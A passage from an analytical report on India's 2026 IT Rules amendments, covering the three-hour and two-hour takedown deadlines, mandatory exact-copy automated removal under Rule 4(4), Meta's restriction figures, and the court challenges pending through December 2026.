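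The incentive these organisations describe is real, although they had reasons to object before they saw any evidence, and nobody could yet have measured the effect in February 2026. The three-hour limit also makes mistakes harder to prevent. Under the old rule, a platform that doubted a notice had 36 hours to ask the user for an explanation or the officer for clarification, but in three hours it will rarely get an answer from either.

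In *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026), SFLC.in objected that the short limits apply "regardless of the nature of the violation". Platforms get three hours to remove a video inciting a mob to attack someone tonight, and the same three hours to remove a defamatory article from last year. The video justifies a very short deadline, but an extra day to review the article would do little further harm.

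This objection also has a basis in constitutional law. Supreme Court Observer cited *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), in which the Supreme Court ruled that restrictions on fundamental rights must use the least intrusive means available. MeitY could have kept 36 hours for most content and set a shorter limit for content that does immediate, irreversible harm. Its decision not to do so is therefore harder to defend than a short deadline in itself.

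Supreme Court Observer also said the limit arguably inverts *Shreya Singhal*, which the publication read as requiring judicial oversight before removal. This claim is weaker, because the judgment also allowed removal on government orders. The amendment leaves the decision with the same authorities and mainly reduces the platform's chance to resist it.

### Ten days' notice and no consultation

Companies had ten days from notification before the rules took effect. The law firm Hogan Lovells called this a narrow window in *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) and advised platforms to review how they escalate urgent notices. CCIA wanted the government to pause the rules and open a new consultation.

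At the closed meeting of 25 February, Krishnan told companies that the government would not reconsider the rules and left after about 20 minutes, according to ThePrint's *Govt refuses to dilute AI content rules* (2026). Representatives of Meta, Google, the Indian social network ShareChat and others said the deadlines were difficult to meet when a post needed human review or legal advice. They also warned that platforms might remove satire, journalism and political comment. Officials replied that companies must not "moral-police" the government and that platforms already met similar deadlines in other countries. They added that the Prime Minister's Office had taken an interest in the matter.

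When ShareChat asked about labelling content cross-posted between platforms, officials answered that a company with a takedown order must take the content down, which did not address labelling. The Internet and Mobile Association of India and the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum broadly supported regulating deepfakes but shared the concerns about definitions and timing. Broadband India Forum, which had publicly doubted that the deadlines were feasible, did not strongly contest them at the meeting.

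Krishnan's argument that companies could have started work when the draft came out does not hold for the removal deadlines, because a company that had implemented the whole draft by 10 February would still have had a system built for 36 hours.

The lack of consultation is the objection with the clearest factual basis. A social media executive told Reuters that the three-hour rule "was never in consultation". MediaNama (2026) filed a freedom of information request asking whether MeitY had consulted the public, other ministries or industry about the limit before adopting it, and whether it had sought the law ministry's view on its legality. MediaNama reported the request on 24 March, and no reply appears to have become public. MeitY may have consulted other ministries in private, but it gave the public no chance to comment on the three-hour limit.

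On the same day, the Indian Express reported that the government was considering a one-hour limit. Bansal (2026) reported in *Govt may cut content takedown timeline for social media* that, according to an official, the decision would depend on how well platforms complied with the existing limits. Good compliance might persuade the government to keep those limits, or convince it that platforms can manage an hour. exchange4media's *Centre weighs 1-hour content takedown rule; Agencies see limited impact on brands* reported that the talks were still preliminary.

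### The same objections and the two-hour limit

Critics said less about the two-hour limit, although it is harder to meet. A takedown notice comes from a court or a senior officer and must state the law and the exact address of the content. A complaint under Rule 3(2)(b) can come from anyone who appears in the content, or from someone acting for them, and the platform itself must decide whether it is justified. If a complaint arrives at 23:00 on Saturday, the platform has until 01:00 on Sunday to act, and it may first have to establish whether the complainant is the person in the picture or whether a representative has that person's permission. Small services need night staff for these complaints, as they do for notices. Companies also had the same ten days to prepare, again without consultation.

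The risk of over-removal depends on the content. Moderators can recognise nudity quickly, and each additional hour online can seriously harm a victim. A false complaint about pictures that an adult performer published willingly could cost the performer income until the platform restored the pictures, but this is usually less harmful than leaving a victim's pictures online while the platform investigates.

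Impersonation is a harder case because Rule 3(2)(b) covers morphed images even when they are not sexual. A politician, or an aide acting for them, could complain about a satirical picture, and the platform would have two hours to decide whether it was impersonation or an obvious joke. No officer would have to give reasons for the removal, so this kind of content has even fewer safeguards under the two-hour limit than under the three-hour one.

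The objection to secret government censorship is much weaker against the two-hour limit because officials do not start the process. SFLC.in's point about the nature of the violation is also weaker, since the rule covers only a few kinds of content, but it still applies because the rule treats them all alike. MeitY could keep the two-hour limit for intimate images and allow longer for impersonation without nudity. Victims of sexual imagery would lose no protection, and platforms would have time to consider whether an impersonation is satire.

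## Automated removal and the court challenges, February to December 2026

Critics of the amendment mostly argued about the takedown deadlines, and few paid attention to a small change in Rule 4(4), which applies only to large platforms. Previously, these platforms had to "endeavour to deploy technology-based measures" to find certain kinds of content. They must now "deploy appropriate technical measures". In February, Khaitan & Co described this as a shift from best efforts to strict compliance. In its FAQ, MeitY calls the new duty mandatory but also "proportionate". By late November, the rule had led to protests at Meta's offices and two petitions in the Delhi High Court.

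### What the tools must find

Under Rule 4(4), a large platform's tools must look for depictions or simulations of rape and child sexual abuse. They must also look for anything "exactly identical in content" to information the platform has already removed under Rule 3(1)(d), according to the text on Indian Kanoon, a database of Indian law. Because a takedown notice can be based on any law, this exact-copy matching can cover any subject, including defamatory articles as well as deepfakes.

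Under the "exactly identical" limit, platforms don't have to judge whether a new post is unlawful, because software only has to establish that it is the same as a removed one. But a news channel may show a removed clip to report on it, and a fact-checker may show it to refute it. If they post the file unchanged, the software will find a match even though their posts may be lawful. It is also unclear whether a photograph with a new caption still counts as identical.

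The safeguards MeitY added to the rule in 2021 require the measures to be proportionate to users' interests in free speech and privacy, and require platforms to provide human oversight and periodic review, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*. The amended rule still requires "appropriate human oversight" and reviews for accuracy and bias, according to the Reuters article *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026). Overseeing a tool is different from having a person review each match, so a platform could argue that checking a sample is enough.

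Under the amendment, platforms do not lose safe harbour by removing content, including with automated tools. MeitY's FAQ limits this assurance to removals "in compliance with the Rules", so a platform that removes posts that are not identical may not be covered. Even then, the platform would face little risk, because a removed post is unlikely to lead to a new claim.

### How one notice can remove many posts

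Suppose a police officer sends a takedown notice about a video at one web address, and 500 other users have posted the same file. The removals could then proceed as follows:

1. The platform removes the video named in the notice within three hours.
2. It computes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code derived from its contents, and stores it.
3. Software compares this fingerprint with those of posts already online and finds the 500 copies.
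4. The platform makes all of them unavailable in India and sends each user an automated message.
5. The software also checks new uploads, so anyone who posts the file later loses it too.

The officer had to give reasons and an exact address for only one post, but the software also removed 500 copies of it. If the notice was wrong, those copies were wrongly removed too. The monthly review by a senior official, introduced in November 2025, covers the notice but not the copies.

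A strict fingerprint changes if someone crops a picture or saves it at a different quality, so it misses altered copies. A more tolerant fingerprint catches them, but sometimes also matches similar but different pictures. Only strict matching clearly fits the words "exactly identical". Meta describes its matches as "100% identical copies", but has not publicly explained in any detail how its system compares posts.

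### The figures for 2026

Meta's transparency reports show a very large increase, which Vengattil and Kalra compare with Google's figures. Two Tech Policy Press articles give figures for the notices themselves. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) cites government data released in August, and *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) cites the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders.

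| What the figure counts | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items Meta restricted in India | July to December 2025 | 41,357 | Vengattil and Kalra |
| Items Meta restricted in India | January to June 2026 | 5.44 million | Vengattil and Kalra |
| Pieces of content in formal requests to Google from India | January to June 2026 | More than 65,000 | Vengattil and Kalra |
| Web addresses agencies sent to platforms | March to July 2026 | About 298,000 | Sinha |
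| Government removal orders | March to July 2026 | Nearly 200,000 | Iyer |

The last two figures may differ because one order can list several addresses. State authorities sent 82% of the addresses.

The number of items Meta restricted rose about 130-fold from one half-year to the next. If nearly all the restrictions came after 20 February, Meta restricted about 41,500 items a day, roughly as many as in the previous six months. The company attributes the rise to automated detection of identical copies rather than to more legal requests. That is plausible, since 298,000 addresses sent to all platforms could hardly account for 5.44 million items on Meta's services alone.

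But the number of notices also rose steeply. Iyer reports only 2,300 orders for the year to October 2025. Each additional notice gives the software something new to match, so the increase probably contributed to Meta's total even if copies make up most of that total.

Indonesia is the only country where Meta restricted more items, with 20.6 million in the same six months. Meta says over 20 million of those were restricted for alleged breaches of gambling law. It has given no similar explanation for the Indian items.

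None of these figures separates synthetic content, which the amendment was written to control, from other removed material. They also don't show how many removals were mistaken. Removing a million copies of one fraudulent advertisement would add a million to Meta's total and harm nobody, while a single mistaken removal could suppress an important news report.

The effect of the three-hour limit is also unknown. Exact-copy matching would have increased removals even if platforms still had 36 hours to act on each notice. The shorter limit increases removals only when a platform would have refused the notice given more time, and Meta was already obeying notices it had reason to doubt. In December 2025 Delhi Police sent Meta notices about two AI-generated videos of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the businessman Gautam Adani, which the opposition Congress party had posted. Meta restricted both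 in India although it said they did not violate its own standards, the news site Scroll reported. Meta cited the risk to its safe harbour and possible criminal penalties for its local staff.

Outsiders have few ways to fill these gaps. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that a freedom of information request about Sahyog notices went unanswered, and that only one police station replied to questions sent to Delhi Police. X has not published recent figures on Indian government requests, and Google does not give details of any automated matching.

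### Does anyone at Meta read the notices?

Iyer also repeats a report from Reporters Without Borders that Meta has connected its systems directly to Sahyog and processes notices without review by its employees. This would go further than exact-copy matching, because software would carry out the original notice as well as search for copies, and nobody at Meta would check the sender's authority or legal reasons.

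The report is plausible, because a direct connection would be an obvious way to meet a three-hour deadline at night, but it remains unconfirmed. Meta's explanation of its figures covers copies, not how it handles the notices. If the report is correct, the human oversight requirement in Rule 4(4) may not help, because it applies to the tools that search for content and not to the handling of notices under Rule 3(1)(d).

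### Disputed removals

The most prominent dispute concerns posts showing Rahul Gandhi of the Congress party, the leader of the opposition in the lower house of Parliament. On 25 November Manu Jain, who runs social media for the party's youth wing, the Indian Youth Congress, filed a petition against Meta, MeitY and the Home Ministry. Between 29 September and 23 November, Meta had told party members that their posts were "unavailable in India". According to *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026), the posts included birthday wishes between party workers, a wedding invitation to Gandhi and material about his lecture at the University of Chicago.

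Jain claims that the restricted posts have only Gandhi's name and photograph in common, and infers that Meta's system uses these as keywords. But the Youth Congress posts about Gandhi so often that a list of its restricted posts would probably feature him whatever the cause. The number of its posts about him that stayed online would be better evidence. Party workers may also have used the same portrait in different greetings. Software that matches part of an image would then catch them all without using keywords, though it would still go beyond exact copies.

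Meta restricted a post by KA Shaji, a journalist in Kerala, with an image of Gandhi and another Congress politician, Shashi Tharoor, among student protesters. Shaji cut out the students and their placards, and Meta restricted the new version too, according to Bar and Bench's *The Meta episode*. Unless someone had separately sent a notice about a picture of just the two men, this also suggests that the system matches images that aren't identical.

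Meta told the Congress party that it is neutral and only follows Indian law. According to Sinha, Meta has called the system an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining. Meta blocked and restored the University of Chicago post on the same day, so it can reverse a restriction quickly, but it is not clear what prompted the reversal.

Meta also restricted two Instagram reels in which LiveLaw, a legal news site, reported on Supreme Court proceedings. If the reels contained footage already identified in a notice, the software may have matched them correctly, as intended. They could still be lawful journalism, and more accurate matching would not prevent such restrictions.

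Other cases are harder to attribute to copying. The editor of Maktoob Media, a news outlet, told the fact-checking site Alt News that the outlet's video about a protest was taken down within minutes of being uploaded on 21 July (*Government orders trigger sweeping Instagram censorship days after CJP protest*). An official could hardly have found the video and written a notice that quickly, which suggests an automated match, but the editor said the video was the outlet's own work. Instagram also restricted the political cartoonist Satish Acharya's account from September to October.

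Users have trouble contesting these decisions because Meta tells them so little. Its message to the Youth Congress members referred to an automated system and the IT Rules, but cited no court order or government notice. According to PRS Legislative Research, the 2021 rules require a large platform that blocks content "on its own accord" to notify the user and offer a way to dispute the decision. It is debatable whether this applies to exact-copy matching, since the law required Meta to look for copies even though nobody ordered it to remove a particular one.

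The government describes the removals very differently. The Press Information Bureau said that most takedowns over the past two years had targeted financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. Surya and Usmani contrast this with an analysis by SFLC.in, which found that most of the content removed after youth protests in 2026 was political. Both claims could be true, because SFLC.in looked at removals connected with one movement and the government described all of them. Even if only 1% of Meta's 5.44 million items were political posts, those 54,400 posts would exceed the total number of items Meta restricted in India in the previous six months.

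### Challenges to Rule 3(1)(d) and Sahyog

X's case is the oldest still pending. X argues that officials must use Section 69A and its safeguards instead of Section 79(3)(b). X lost before a single judge of the Karnataka High Court in September 2025 and appealed to a larger bench. DigiPub News India Foundation, which represents digital news publishers, also appealed. In the Bombay High Court, the comedian Kunal Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani filed separate petitions against the rule and the portal.

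On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed all four High Court cases while it considered the government's request that it take them over, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The stay did not suspend Rule 3(1)(d) or Sahyog, so agencies could continue to send notices.

The government argued that the cases raised identical questions and that High Courts had read *Shreya Singhal* in contradictory ways, according to The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*. The Karnataka court had relied on that judgment to uphold Rule 3(1)(d), and the Bombay court to strike down a different rule, which concerned posts about the central government that an official fact-checking unit identified as false. The Tech Trace pointed out that the two rules do different things. No High Court had yet disagreed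 with Karnataka about Rule 3(1)(d), but a single national ruling would still be useful because the IT Rules apply throughout India.

The Supreme Court set the next hearing for 10 August. It does not appear to have decided on the transfer by early December. On 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned the Kamra and Jagtiani petitions without setting a new date, as Benwal (2026) reported in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*.

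The stay did not cover a case in Gujarat, where the High Court had directed X to join Sahyog. X asked the court on 14 August to modify that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). X faced an order to use the portal while its challenge to the portal's legality was on hold.

Users did win one case on 5 October, when the Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside a police notice that had led Facebook to block a news company's page (Bar and Bench, *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*). The police said that one of the company's directors was accused of extortion and was using the page to intimidate the victim. Justice Tribhuvan Dahiya held that natural justice requires an authority to give the user a copy of the notice at the same time as it notifies the platform.

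The notice was also invalid because it came from a Superintendent of Police, who ranks below a Deputy Inspector General. Facebook had blocked the page anyway, as one would expect if nobody reads the notices, though a hurried employee could also have missed the problem.

The ruling does not bind other High Courts. It also does little for users whose posts are removed through exact-copy matching, because an officer can send a copy of the notice to the user it concerns but does not know who else has posted the same file.

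### Challenges to Rule 4(4)

Both petitions against Rule 4(4) are in the Delhi High Court. LiveLaw wants its reels restored and also challenges mandatory automated blocking. LiveLaw (2026) reported that the court issued notice on its petition on 19 November. Issuing notice asks the other side to respond and does not imply that the court has accepted any of the arguments.

Jain's petition came before the court on 3 December. *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC* (Biswas, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer, Arvind Datar, argued that the Youth Congress should first have used the complaints procedure in the IT Rules, and that the challenge to the law was a matter between the petitioner and the central government. The judges did not rule on either point. They listed the case for 18 January 2027 because the lawyer due to argue it for Jain was unavailable. The court appears to have issued no further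 order by 5 December, so Rule 4(4) remained in force.

Datar's point about the complaints procedure is weaker after the Punjab and Haryana ruling, in which the judge rejected a similar argument from the state because the company had never received a copy of the notice. The Youth Congress members say they have not seen one either. Datar is right that the government must defend the validity of the rule. But Rule 4(4) does not require Meta to remove posts that are not identical copies, so if its system does so, Meta must answer for that itself. The court could therefore uphold the rule and still find that Meta applied it too broadly.

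The Delhi cases also depend on the Supreme Court. Exact-copy matching starts from content removed under Rule 3(1)(d), so if the Supreme Court ended officials' power to send takedown notices, platforms would have to match only what courts had ordered them to remove. The government has said it expects more petitions against the IT Rules and wants the Supreme Court to hear them as well, which could delay the Delhi cases further. Several states are due to hold elections in early 2027, and the Youth Congress says the restrictions could cut the party off from voters before then.
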